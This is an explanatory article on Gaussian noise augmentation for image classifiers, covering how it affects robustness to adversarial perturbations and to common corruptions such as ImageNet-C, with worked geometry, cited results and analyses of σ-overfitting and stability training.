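# Training Image Classifiers on Gaussian Noise: Effects on Adversarial Robustness and on Robustness to Other Noise

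## Random noise and adversarial perturbations: what is being compared

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Gaussian noise augmentation adds a random number, drawn from a normal distribution, to every pixel value of a training image and leaves the label unchanged. A network trained this way makes fewer mistakes on grainy pictures, as expected. It also becomes somewhat harder to fool with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to make the network err. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, called this second improvement moderate and got a larger one by training on adversarial perturbations.

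### Images as points

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with a value for red, green and blue. Together, these values are the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per value. Much of the research on noise and attacks uses CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs. Krizhevsky describes it in *The CIFAR-10 dataset* as 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is a point in a space of d = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 dimensions. ImageNet has more than 14 million hand-labelled photographs, though most experiments use a subset with a thousand classes. At a common input size of 224 by 224 pixels, an ImageNet picture has 150,528 values.

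A classifier assigns a label to every point in the input space. This divides the space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where regions with different labels meet. A change to an image x is a displacement δ, which causes an error if x + δ lies on the wrong side of the boundary. The image's distance to the boundary is the length of the shortest displacement that causes an error.

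Researchers mainly measure a displacement δ by its ℓ2 size, which is its straight-line length √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²), or by its ℓ∞ size, which is the largest change to any single value. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a perturbation changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.03. Its ℓ∞ size is 0.03 and its ℓ2 size is 0.03 × √3,072, or about 1.7. A perturbation that changes only one value by 0.03 has the same ℓ∞ size, but its ℓ2 size is 0.03.

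### Chosen perturbations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, treated the search for an adversarial perturbation as an optimisation problem. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the shortest perturbation r such that the network assigns the wrong label to x + r and every pixel value of x + r stays between 0 and 1. Because this problem is hard to solve exactly for neural networks, they used an approximation, as most later attacks do. The distance that an attack finds is therefore an upper bound on the distance from x to the decision boundary.

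Faster attacks use the gradient. Training a network already requires a loss L, a number that grows as the network's output departs from the correct label, and the calculation that gives the slope of the loss with respect to the network's weights also gives its slope with respect to each pixel value. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, took a single step: they moved every pixel value up or down by ε, whichever direction raised the loss. Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker allows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps instead. In its ℓ∞ form the rule is

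x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ),

where y is the correct label, α the step size, and Π an operation that returns the image to the nearest point within the budget whenever a step has overshot it.

A white-box attack uses the network's own gradients, while a black-box attack works without them, for instance by computing the perturbation on another network. This often works because many perturbations made for one network also fool others. Szegedy and colleagues found that this holds even for networks trained on entirely different images.

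Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned PGD into a training method. Their version of adversarial training looks for the weights θ that minimise

E[ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

where the maximum runs over all perturbations δ within the budget and E is the average over training images. In practice the trainer attacks the current network at every step and then trains it on the perturbed images. On CIFAR-10 the resulting network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly. Its robust accuracy, the share of test images it still got right after an attack, was 45.8% against twenty steps of white-box PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. With the same budget it was 56.1% against the one-step attack, and 64.2% against PGD perturbations computed on a separately trained copy. So a robust accuracy is hard to interpret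 unless one knows the attack as well as the budget, and it flatters the network whenever a stronger attack exists.

### Random noise and other corruptions

Gaussian noise of level σ is a displacement z whose d coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Although every coordinate is random, the length of z is almost fixed. The squared length is z₁² + … + z_d², a sum of d terms that average σ² each. The sum comes to about σ²d, and the length to about σ√d. With thousands of terms the large and small ones offset each other, and the length varies from draw to draw with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ, however many dimensions there are. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.1 the length is 0.1 × √3,072, or about 5.54, give or take 0.07. (Some implementations clip noisy values back into the valid pixel range, which shortens the noise a little.)

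Ford and colleagues describe both noise and attacks using the error set, which is all the points that the classifier gets wrong. Error in noise is the probability that a noisy copy of an image falls in this set. An attack looks for the point in this set nearest to the image. A classifier can have low error in noise but still be vulnerable to attacks if the error set is close to the image but takes up only a small part of the space that noisy copies reach.

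Gaussian noise is also one of many kinds of image damage that occur without an adversary. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) collected fifteen of them in ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies each to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. Three are types of noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse) and four are types of blur. The rest are snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. ImageNet-C's files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so its images with Gaussian noise also have slight compression damage.

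Scores on these benchmarks are averages. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as expected accuracy over a range of corruptions that are the same for every classifier, whereas adversarial robustness concerns the worst perturbation for one classifier. Their summary score divides a network's error on each corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, so that hard corruptions do not dominate, and then averages over all fifteen corruptions. They discourage training on the benchmark's own corruptions. Gaussian noise is one of the fifteen, and Ford and colleagues, who trained with it, left it out when they reported overall performance.

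### Pixel scales

Most image files store each value in 8 bits, as a whole number from 0 to 255. Many papers divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1, and σ and ε follow that convention here unless the text gives another. Many programs also normalise the input: they subtract one number from every value and divide by another, typically the mean and standard deviation of the dataset's pixels. Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0*, a guide to a software library for attacks and defences, include both numbers among the settings of a classifier. The subtraction has no effect on the size of a perturbation, since it shifts the original and the altered image equally. The division does. If the divisor is 0.25, the same perturbation looks four times as large after normalisation:

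| Quantity | Scale 0 to 255 | Scale 0 to 1 | After division by 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ℓ∞ budget of Mądry and colleagues | 8 | 0.031 | 0.125 |
| Noise level σ = 0.1 | 25.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Noise level σ = 0.4 | 102 | 0.4 | 1.6 |

Values of ε are easy to misread because they depend on how the pixels are scaled. In a well-known demonstration, Goodfellow and colleagues fooled an ImageNet classifier with ε = 0.007, which they equate with the smallest step of an 8-bit image. On the 0 to 1 scale that step is 1/255, or about 0.004, but their 0.007 applies to the image after the network has converted the pixel values. Their ε of 0.1 for CIFAR-10 also applies to preprocessed images, which have a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, and is hard to relate to the original pixels without knowing the preprocessing.

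### Long noise and short attacks

Adversarial perturbations can cause far more errors than random noise of the same length. Szegedy and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 grey pixels each, using three small networks that each misclassified about 2% of unaltered test digits. Adversarial perturbations with a root-mean-square change of about 0.06 per pixel, or an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, raised the attacked network's error rate to 100%. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.06, which has the same typical length, left the error rates between 2.2% and 2.6%. In another trial, noise with σ = 1 made the digits hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right.

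An attacker who chooses the perturbation can cause an error with a much shorter one than random noise requires. In a CIFAR-10 example from Ford and colleagues, noise of length 2.22 (σ = 0.04) led the network to label the image "frog" in 0.21% of draws. PGD found an error at distance 0.159, fourteen times closer. The gap was wider for one ImageNet picture. Noise of length 31.4 produced a particular wrong label, a breed of poodle, in 0.1% of draws, while an attack that could aim for any wrong label succeeded at distance 0.024.

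This makes it puzzling that training on random noise should help against attacks at all. At σ = 0.1, nearly all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie at a distance close to 5.5 from it. After standard training, which uses neither noise nor adversarial perturbations, a network can be fooled by perturbations of length well under 1, and random noise at this σ is almost never that small.

Training on Gaussian noise can protect a classifier against adversarial perturbations, at least very short ones. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) reports an experiment with training noise of σ = 0.08, which has an expected length of 4.8. Under attacks of length 0.15, accuracy was 12.86% without the noise and 92.84% with it. According to the paper, noise inflates the region the training data cover, like a balloon around the clean images, and such short perturbations stay well inside it. This is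 more an analogy than an account of the mechanism. Because 0.15 is a small budget, the result also leaves open how far the protection extends to longer perturbations.

### From regulariser to defence

Training with noise is older than the problem of adversarial perturbations. Around 1990 researchers used it to reduce overfitting, the tendency of a network to fit chance features of a small training set. Koistinen and Holmstrom, in *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training with Noise*, trained small networks to separate two classes of four-dimensional points. With 44 training examples, added noise cut the average error rate from 28.1% to 18.9%; with 176 examples it fell from 21.0% to 14.5%, against a theoretical optimum of 11.6%. They warned against choosing the amount of noise blindly. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, then showed that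 a small amount of noise acts like a penalty on networks whose output changes steeply with the input. This work aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary data and did not consider attackers.

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues (2013) with the first empirical observation of adversarial perturbations. Within a year, two groups had tried noise as a remedy, with different results. Goodfellow and colleagues expected little from it. Noise with mean zero is as likely to push an image away from the boundary as towards it, so many noisy copies are no harder to classify than the original. In their MNIST test, a network without special training misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images. Training with random changes of up to ε per pixel gave error rates of 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the type of noise, while adversarial training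 reduced the error to 17.9%.

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, did find a small benefit. When they trained an MNIST network with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.1, the average distortion, their measure of how large a perturbation an attacker needed, rose from 0.087 to 0.095. The two findings are compatible. Goodfellow and colleagues used non-Gaussian noise and counted errors at a single large perturbation budget (ε = 0.25, a quarter of the pixel range), where a slight shift of the boundary would barely change the count. Gu and Rigazio could detect such a shift because they measured the size of the perturbation itself.

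Gaussian noise became a defence in its own right when *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks* (Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat, 2017) proposed it together with a change to the network's internal units. Zantedeschi and colleagues argued that adversarial training strengthens a network in only a few directions around each image, whereas random noise covers many. Their training objective has the same outer form as the one Mądry and colleagues had published a month earlier, but it averages the loss over random perturbations instead of taking the maximum over all allowed ones.

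## How noise is added during training, and how well networks learn to classify noisy images

Gaussian noise augmentation needs only a small change to an ordinary training program. A network learns from small groups of images, called batches, and one pass through the whole training set is an epoch. For each batch the program draws Gaussian noise of level σ and adds it to the images. It then clips the result to the valid range, so that anything below 0 becomes 0 and anything above 1 becomes 1. If a pixel value is 0.92 and the draw is +0.13, the network gets 1, not 1.05. The program runs the network on the noisy images, compares its outputs with the original labels, and adjusts the weights θ a little in the direction that lowers the average loss:

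θ ← θ − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇_θ L(θ, clip(x_i + δ_i), y_i)

Here B is the number of images in the batch, δ_i is the noise for image x_i, and η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustment. The next batch gets new noise.

Normalisation should come after the noise. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) add noise to the raw pixel values, clip, and then normalise. Normalisation divides ImageNet pixel values by about 0.225, so noise with σ = 0.1 added after normalising would be equivalent to noise with σ = 0.0225 on the raw pixels.

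Over many batches, these steps minimise an average over both images and noise:

E_(x,y) E_δ [ L(θ, clip(x + δ), y) ], with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Training on noise takes much less computation than adversarial training because its inner step is an average. A single random draw per image is enough to estimate that average, whereas adversarial training must find a maximum, which takes extra gradient calculations at every step. According to *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021), adversarial training with even a one-step attack takes twice as much computation as standard training.

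Clipping matters mainly at high noise levels. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet image, unclipped noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 0.5 × √150,528, or 194. Rusak and colleagues give 135 as the typical length at that σ, and clipping accounts for the difference. Clipping also makes the noise average something other than zero at the ends of the pixel range. At σ = 0.5, a black pixel averages about 0.2 after noise is added, and a white one about 0.8.

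### Choices within the procedure

Two groups can both report "training with Gaussian noise" and mean rather different things. The ImageNet experiments of Ford and colleagues and Rusak and colleagues differ in nearly every setting:

| Setting | Ford and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Network | Inception v3 | ResNet-50 |
| Starting point | Random weights, 130 epochs | Finished network, 30 to 90 further epochs |
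| Noise level | Uniform between 0 and a maximum | One fixed σ, or a random pick from a short list |
| Share of noisy images | All | Half of each batch |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 70 |

The noise level is the setting most likely to cause confusion. When Ford and colleagues write σ = 0.4, they mean that σ is drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.4 for each image, so the average is 0.2. This also affects the length of the noise vector, which is nearly constant for a fixed σ but spreads evenly from zero to the maximum σ times √d when σ is drawn this way. On CIFAR-10 with a maximum of 0.1, about 9% of the noise vectors are shorter than 0.5, whereas a fixed σ of 0.1 would almost never produce one that short.

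Rusak and colleagues leave half of each batch clean to keep accuracy on clean images high. They also fine-tune an already trained network at a low learning rate. Training from random weights for 120 epochs gave worse results.

Noise can be drawn once or repeatedly. Ford and colleagues draw new noise for every image in every batch, so over the 200 epochs of their CIFAR-10 training, the network trains on each image with 200 different noise patterns. The software library that Nicolae and colleagues describe can instead prepare the data before training, either by adding noisy copies of the images to the dataset or by adding noise to the existing images. This is convenient because the training code doesn't have to change, but the same noise patterns then repeat in every epoch, and a large network may memorise them.

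It is hard to tell how much each setting contributes, because the experiments by Rusak and colleagues and by Ford and colleagues differ in architecture, starting point, noise level and share of clean images all at once. On the Gaussian noise images in ImageNet-C's compressed files, the fixed-σ network of Rusak and colleagues got 58% right, up from 29% before fine-tuning. On the same files, Ford and colleagues measured 40.3% with noise training and 36.6% without it. Compression also affected the gain. When Ford and colleagues applied the noise themselves and skipped the compression, noise training raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5%.

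### Accuracy on noisy images

Even a network that has trained on millions of noisy images misclassifies some images with the same kind of noise, and it makes more errors as the noise gets stronger. Ford and colleagues trained a large network on noisy CIFAR-10 images and tested it in the same noise. At σ = 0.025 it classified 94.8% of the test images correctly, about as many as a network with standard training gets right on clean images. Its accuracy was 90.4% at σ = 0.075, 77.5% at σ = 0.15, and 62.2% at σ = 0.25.

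Accuracy on the training images with noise added stayed at 99.4% or higher throughout, and was 99.9% at σ = 0.15. The network cannot have reached this by memorising noise patterns, because the noise was new each time. It had learned to recognise 50,000 particular photographs through almost any noise of that strength, but this ability carried over only partly to photographs it had not trained on. Ford and colleagues point out that in adversarial training, robustness on the training images also fails to carry over fully to the test images.

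On ImageNet the pattern is different:

| Maximum σ in training | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean test images | 75.9% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 74.2% | 73.3% | 72.4% |
| Noisy test images | not given | 73.9% | 70.9% | 65.2% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
| Noisy training images | not given | 89.0% | 85.7% | 78.3% | 71.7% | 65.2% |

On ImageNet, the gap in accuracy between noisy training images and noisy test images narrows from 15.1 points to 11.2 as the noise gets stronger. Accuracy on the training images falls, and at the highest noise setting the network gets a third of them wrong. So the network fits its noisy training data on CIFAR-10 but generalises poorly, while on ImageNet it fails to fit the noisy training data. More training images would presumably help on CIFAR-10, and a larger network or longer training on ImageNet.

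The ImageNet figures for noisy images are probably averages over σ from zero to the maximum. The network trained with a maximum of 0.4 scored 65.2% in the table but 57% on the benchmark's most severe Gaussian noise, which has σ = 0.38. If the CIFAR-10 figures are averaged the same way, accuracy at exactly σ = 0.15 was lower than 77.5%.

Training on noise greatly reduces errors on noisy images but does not eliminate them, and the remaining errors are spread across much of the test set rather than confined to a few unusually difficult images. Ford and colleagues estimated the error rate on noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, using a network trained and tested at σ = 0.1. For about 40% of the images, the network misclassified at least one noisy copy in a thousand.

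### The price on clean images, and how much noise is enough

Noise training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In the ImageNet table, the loss is 0.4 points at a maximum σ of 0.1 and 3.5 points at 0.8. Keeping part of the data clean seems to reduce the loss. Rusak and colleagues kept half of each batch clean, and their network's accuracy fell only 0.2 points, from 76.1% to 75.9%, with a fixed σ of 0.5, which is higher than most of the maximums in that table. However, their network had been trained on clean images before they added noise, so the clean half of each batch may not fully explain the small loss.

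*The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification* (2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, examines how small the share of noisy training images can be. Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with nine shares of noisy images, from none to all. They used noise levels of σ = 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and repeated every combination ten times. They then tested each network on clean images and on images with the noise level used in its training.

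Adding noise to just 5% of the training images greatly improved accuracy on noisy test images, and beyond about 10% (4,500 of the 45,000 images) accuracy barely changed. On clean test images, accuracy stayed fairly stable at σ = 0.1 whatever the share of noisy training images, but at σ = 0.3 and 0.5 it fell as the share grew. Training with the strongest noise also gave the lowest accuracy on noisy images, though still higher than training on clean images alone. Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues recommend a low or moderate σ and a small share of noisy images.

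This advice is useful to someone who expects noisy images and knows roughly how strong the noise will be, and it suggests that adding noise to every training image is wasteful. It is less informative about robustness in general, because the training and test noise always had the same σ and the study included no adversarial attacks. A 10% share might be enough for familiar noise but too little for other noise or adversarial attacks.

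### Overfitting to the noise level

A network can become too well adapted to one σ, which Kireev and colleagues named σ-overfitting. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.05 on every image, then measured its average loss on 1,000 test images at noise levels from 0 to 0.1. The loss was lowest just under σ = 0.05 and rose on both sides. The network had a higher loss on clean images than on moderately noisy ones, even though clean images are ordinarily easier to recognise.

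The geometry of Gaussian noise helps explain this. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 has a length of about 2.8, so nearly every noisy training example lies close to a sphere of that radius around its original image. The clean image is at the centre, where this network never trained. Kireev and colleagues point out that a low average loss on the sphere does not guarantee a low loss inside it. Adversarial training, whose objective covers the whole ball within the perturbation budget, did not show the problem in their tests.

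*Training Image Derivatives* (Avrutskiy, 2023) reports similar evidence from a different task, estimating the coordinates of a cube's corners from a 41-by-41-pixel picture. Avrutskiy trained networks of several sizes with noise of σ = 0.055, redrawn every epoch. As the networks grew, their error on noisy training images slowly fell, but their error on clean test images rose from 1.93% with 1.5 million weights to 3.98% with 12 million. Error also rose at other noise levels, and the larger network did worse than the smaller one even on clean versions of the training images. Size alone did not cause the higher error, since the network with 12 million weights had a test error of 0.45% when trained without noise. With noise, the extra capacity went into fitting one particular amount of it.

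Kireev and colleagues recommend Rusak and colleagues' remedy of adding noise to only half of each batch. With this change, accuracy rose from 92.5% to 93.2% on clean images and from 80.5% to 85.0% on common corruptions. The networks in their loss experiment also differed in σ (0.1 for the one trained with half-noisy batches, 0.05 for the other), so the improvement may not come only from leaving half of each batch clean.

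They contrast this remedy with that of Ford and colleagues, who added noise to every image. The contrast is a little unfair because Ford and colleagues drew σ from a range that starts at zero, so many of their training images were almost clean. Their ImageNet networks also did better on clean images than on noisy ones at every setting. These accuracy figures show no sign of σ-overfitting, although loss can rise without lowering accuracy.

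Including clean images in each batch does not fully solve the problem either. Rusak and colleagues compared a network trained with a fixed σ of 0.5 to one trained with σ drawn from five values between 0.08 and 0.38, the levels of Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Half of each batch was clean in both cases. The fixed-σ network scored 58% on the benchmark's Gaussian noise and the other scored 67%, even though the fixed-σ network had trained on stronger noise than any in the test. The fixed-σ network did slightly better on corruptions other than noise. Training with a range of σ is safer when the goal is accuracy on Gaussian noise of unknown strength.

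### Stability training

All of these variants compare the network's output on a noisy image with the image's label. *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2016) instead compares it with the network's output on the clean image, because ordinary noise augmentation had caused underfitting, meaning the network no longer fitted the original task well. On a task of ranking images by similarity, the score fell from 7,312 without noise to 6,300 with σ = 0.1 and 5,065 with σ = 0.2. The ImageNet results of Ford and colleagues show a milder version of the same problem, but their CIFAR-10 network fitted the data without difficulty, reaching 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images.

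Stability training uses a loss with two parts:

L_total = L₀(x, y) + α · D( f(x), f(x′) )

The task loss L₀ depends only on the clean image x and its label. The second part measures how far the output f(x′) for a noisy copy x′ departs from the output f(x) for the clean image, and α sets its weight. For classification, where the outputs are probabilities P, the measure is

D = − Σ_j P(j | x) · log P(j | x′),

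with the sum running over all classes j. Suppose there are two classes and the network gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 on the clean image. If it gives 0.6 and 0.4 on the noisy copy, D is 0.55. If the two outputs agree exactly, D falls to 0.33. It does not fall to zero, because this formula is a cross-entropy: it adds the uncertainty of the clean prediction to the disagreement between the two. The penalty therefore favours confident predictions as well as stable ones. And since the label plays no part in D, a network that is wrong about the clean image pays no extra penalty for being wrong in the same way about the noisy copy.

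Running every image twice would slow training. Zheng and colleagues avoided most of the slowdown by training on the task loss alone at first and adding the stability term only during fine-tuning, when they adjusted just the last layers of the network. In their experiments this worked as well as using the full loss on the whole network from the start. They used Gaussian noise as a general stand-in for the small distortions that compression, resizing and cropping cause in everyday pictures. They were not trying to make networks robust to adversarial attacks or to noise itself.

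*Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training* (Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff, 2019) compared stability training, which uses the extra term, with plain augmentation on ImageNet data. Stability training did as well as augmentation or better for specific transformations, and it depended much less on the choice of settings. It also improved robustness over a wider range of distortion strengths, where a network overfitted to one σ does badly.

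## Why training on noise moves the decision boundary, and why only a little

Noise training lowers the expected loss over random displacements of each image. For a linear model, we can calculate exactly how this moves the decision boundary. The same calculation holds approximately for neural networks, and the ways it fails help explain why they gain so little protection against attacks.

### A linear model with squared loss

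A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results: f(x) = w·x + b. Suppose there are two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, and the model learns by minimising the squared loss (f(x) − y)². Its decision boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0. Noise z changes the output by w·z, so the expected loss on noisy copies of x is

E[(f(x) + w·z − y)²] = (f(x) − y)² + 2(f(x) − y)·E[w·z] + E[(w·z)²].

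The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero. In the last term, w·z is a sum of independent draws with total variance σ²w₁² + … + σ²w_d². This leaves

expected loss = clean loss + σ²‖w‖².

The result is exact at every noise level, as long as the program does not clip the noisy values. Training a linear model on unlimited noisy copies is therefore the same as training it on clean images with a penalty on large weights, a method called ridge regression.

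The penalty shrinks some weights much more than others. Suppose the features are independent with mean zero, and feature i has standard deviation s_i and covariance c_i with the label. The part of the average loss that depends on w_i is w_i²(s_i² + σ²) − 2w_i c_i, which is lowest at w_i = c_i/(s_i² + σ²). Without noise the best weight would be c_i/s_i². Noise therefore multiplies each weight by

s_i² / (s_i² + σ²).

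At σ = 0.1 this factor is 0.99 for a feature with s = 1, 0.20 for s = 0.05, and 0.01 for s = 0.01. A feature that varies much more than the noise keeps nearly all its weight, while one that varies much less loses nearly all of it. The calculation also applies to patterns across many pixels, such as overall brightness or (usually much weaker) fine texture, because Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction.

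The distance from x to the boundary is |f(x)|/‖w‖. Multiplying w and b by the same number leaves this distance unchanged, so the boundary moves only because the weights shrink unequally. The weights on weak features matter most, because a large one adds a lot to ‖w‖ but little to |f(x)|.

Suppose a model has b = 0 and two features, one with s = 1 and weight 0.5, the other with s = 0.01 and weight 25. For an image with feature values 1 and 0.01, the output is 0.75 and the distance to the boundary is 0.03. An attacker can reach the boundary just by lowering the second feature by 0.03. After training with noise of σ = 0.1, the weights are about 0.495 and 0.248, the output is 0.50, and the distance is 0.90, which is 30 times as large.

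The model loses some accuracy in return. If an image of class +1 has feature values −0.3 and 0.01, the original weights give an output of +0.10, which is correct. The new weights give −0.15, which is wrong, because the noise-trained model can hardly use the weak feature, which was informative.

### Networks: a penalty on steep outputs

A network's output is not linear, but close to an image its slope and curvature describe it fairly well. *Invariant backpropagation* (2015) gives the approximation for any loss L: the expected loss under noise is about L(x) + (σ²/2)·Tr H(x), where Tr H(x) is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each input value. For squared loss this becomes

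E[(f(x + z) − y)²] ≈ (f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y)·∇²f(x).

Here ∇f(x) is the slope of the output and ∇²f(x) is the sum of its second derivatives. In a linear model the slope is w and the second derivatives are zero, so the formula reduces to the exact result above.

The term σ²‖∇f(x)‖² penalises a network whose output changes steeply near its training images. The distance from an image x to the boundary is roughly |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖, as long as the slope stays about the same between x and the boundary, so a gentler slope tends to lengthen that distance.

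The last term is harder to interpret because it can be negative. Bishop showed that it can be ignored at the end of training if the noise is small, the dataset is large and the network is flexible enough. Under those conditions, the best output at x is the average label at x plus a correction of order σ². The average of f(x) − y is then of order σ², so the whole term is of order σ⁴. Individual errors may still be large, since only their average has to be small.

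Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability they give the correct label. Bishop derived a similar penalty for this loss. Write p for the probability that the network gives a class, and a for the raw score that it converts into p with the logistic function. The penalty for that output is then

(σ²/2)·p(1 − p)·‖∇a(x)‖².

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p = 0.5 but 0.0099 when p = 0.99. Training with small noise therefore penalizes the slope only weakly near images the network already classifies with confidence, and by the end of training these are most of the training set.

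All of this depends on the noise being small. At σ = 0.1, the Euclidean distance between a CIFAR-10 image and its noisy copy is about 5.5, and the slope at the original may be a poor guide to the output that far away. Many networks are also piecewise linear, so the second derivatives are zero within each piece, and the slope in one piece gives no information about the others that a long displacement crosses. *Noise Injection* (Grandvalet et al., 1997) showed that the quality of such approximations depends on how smooth the network is overall, and suggested combining noise with an explicit penalty on roughness.

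Dropping the second-derivative term is also open to question. *Neglected Hessian component explains mysteries in Sharpness regularization* (2024) examines the same step for noise added to a network's weights instead of its inputs. In that case the term has a significant effect, and regularizing it through weight noise harms training. Input noise could behave differently.

Finally, noise alone does little to keep the network's output from curving. *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (2011) shows that noise penalizes large second derivatives of the output only when the training objective already includes a suitable penalty. The noise penalty can therefore be low for a network whose output changes slowly at the training images but curves sharply elsewhere.

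### From error in noise to distance

For a flat boundary, the error in noise determines the distance exactly. Suppose the boundary is a distance t from the image. A noisy copy crosses it only if the noise moves the image by more than t in the one direction perpendicular to the boundary. The movement in any single direction is a normal draw with standard deviation σ, so the error in noise is μ = Φ(−t/σ), where Φ(u) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below u. Solving for t gives

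t = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The distance to a flat boundary depends on the error rate and σ, not on the number of dimensions. Ford and colleagues illustrate this with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, which puts the boundary at distance 0.23. In three dimensions, the noise has a typical length of 0.17, which is close to that distance. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, its typical length is 5.54, over twenty times the distance, but it still crosses the boundary only 1% of the time because nearly all of it is parallel to the boundary.

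Noise of length 5.54 typically moves an image only about 0.1 towards or away from the boundary, which is similar to the length of the perturbations that fool ordinary networks. This is why training on such long noise can offer some protection against short perturbations.

The formula also shows how expensive distance is:

| Error in noise | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
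| 1% | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.93 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 0.62 | 1.24 |
| One in a million | 0.48 | 0.95 | 1.90 |
| Length of the noise on CIFAR-10 | 5.5 | 11.1 | 22.2 |

At a fixed σ, each tenfold cut in the error rate increases the distance to the decision boundary by less than the one before. At σ = 0.1, going from 10% to 1% adds 0.10, and going from 1% to 0.1% adds 0.08. A distance of 0.5 would require an error rate of about 3 in 10 million. With stronger noise, an error rate of 1% would give the same distance, but σ would have to be about 0.21, which means noise of length 12. Networks make many errors in strong noise even after training on it. The CIFAR-10 network of Ford and colleagues has an error rate of 38% at σ = 0.25.

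The σ = 0.1 network misclassified at least one in a thousand noisy copies of about 40% of the test images. If the decision boundary were flat, all of those images would lie within 0.31 of an error.

Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula describes real networks. For each test image, they found the σ at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. They tested networks with standard training, networks trained on noise, and an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. Adversarial perturbations are therefore about as short as we would expect from the networks' error rates in noise, and no strange boundary shape is needed to explain them.

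Training on noise and adversarial training both increased the amount of noise a network could tolerate and the distance to its nearest error. Noise training had more effect on noise tolerance than adversarial training did, and less effect on the distance. The adversarially trained network departed furthest from the prediction, because its errors were further away than its error rate in noise implied.

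The plotted results are medians over groups of 50 images, so they can hide single images that depart widely from the formula. One example is the ImageNet picture that the model sometimes labeled a poodle when noise was added. The formula predicts an error at distance 0.246 from the rate of that mistake, and an attack aimed at the poodle label found one at 0.189. But the nearest known error, which had a different label, was at 0.024. The nearest error of any kind can therefore be much closer than the formula predicts from the rate of one kind of error in noise.

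For a curved boundary, the formula gives neither an upper nor a lower bound on the distance from the clean image to the nearest error. A network that was right everywhere within distance 3 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond would err on almost every noisy copy at σ = 0.1, yet no attack shorter than 3 could fool it. A network can also have a low error rate in noise and still have an error close to the image, which is the dangerous case. For a boundary of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives an upper bound of the same form on the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error, but not on the distance from the clean image.

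### Thin regions that noise almost never hits

Suppose a network misclassifies a small region near an image. The region begins 0.05 from the image in one direction, but it is narrow, containing only points whose displacement in each of ten other directions is less than 0.02. An attacker can reach it with a perturbation of length 0.05. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 goes far enough in the first direction in 31% of draws, but stays within 0.02 in any given one of the other directions in only 16%. The chance that a draw meets all eleven conditions is about 3 in a billion. From that error rate, the flat-boundary formula would put the nearest error at a distance of 0.58, almost twelve times the true distance.

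Training would not remove this region. Two hundred epochs on CIFAR-10 produce 10 million noisy images. Even if every training image had a region like this one, the expected number of noisy images landing in one during the whole run would be 0.03 at σ = 0.1. Weaker noise would land in it more often, in about 4 of 100,000 draws at σ = 0.03, which is one argument for drawing σ from a range. But weak noise would miss the region too if it were equally narrow in a hundred directions, and a CIFAR-10 image has thousands of directions.

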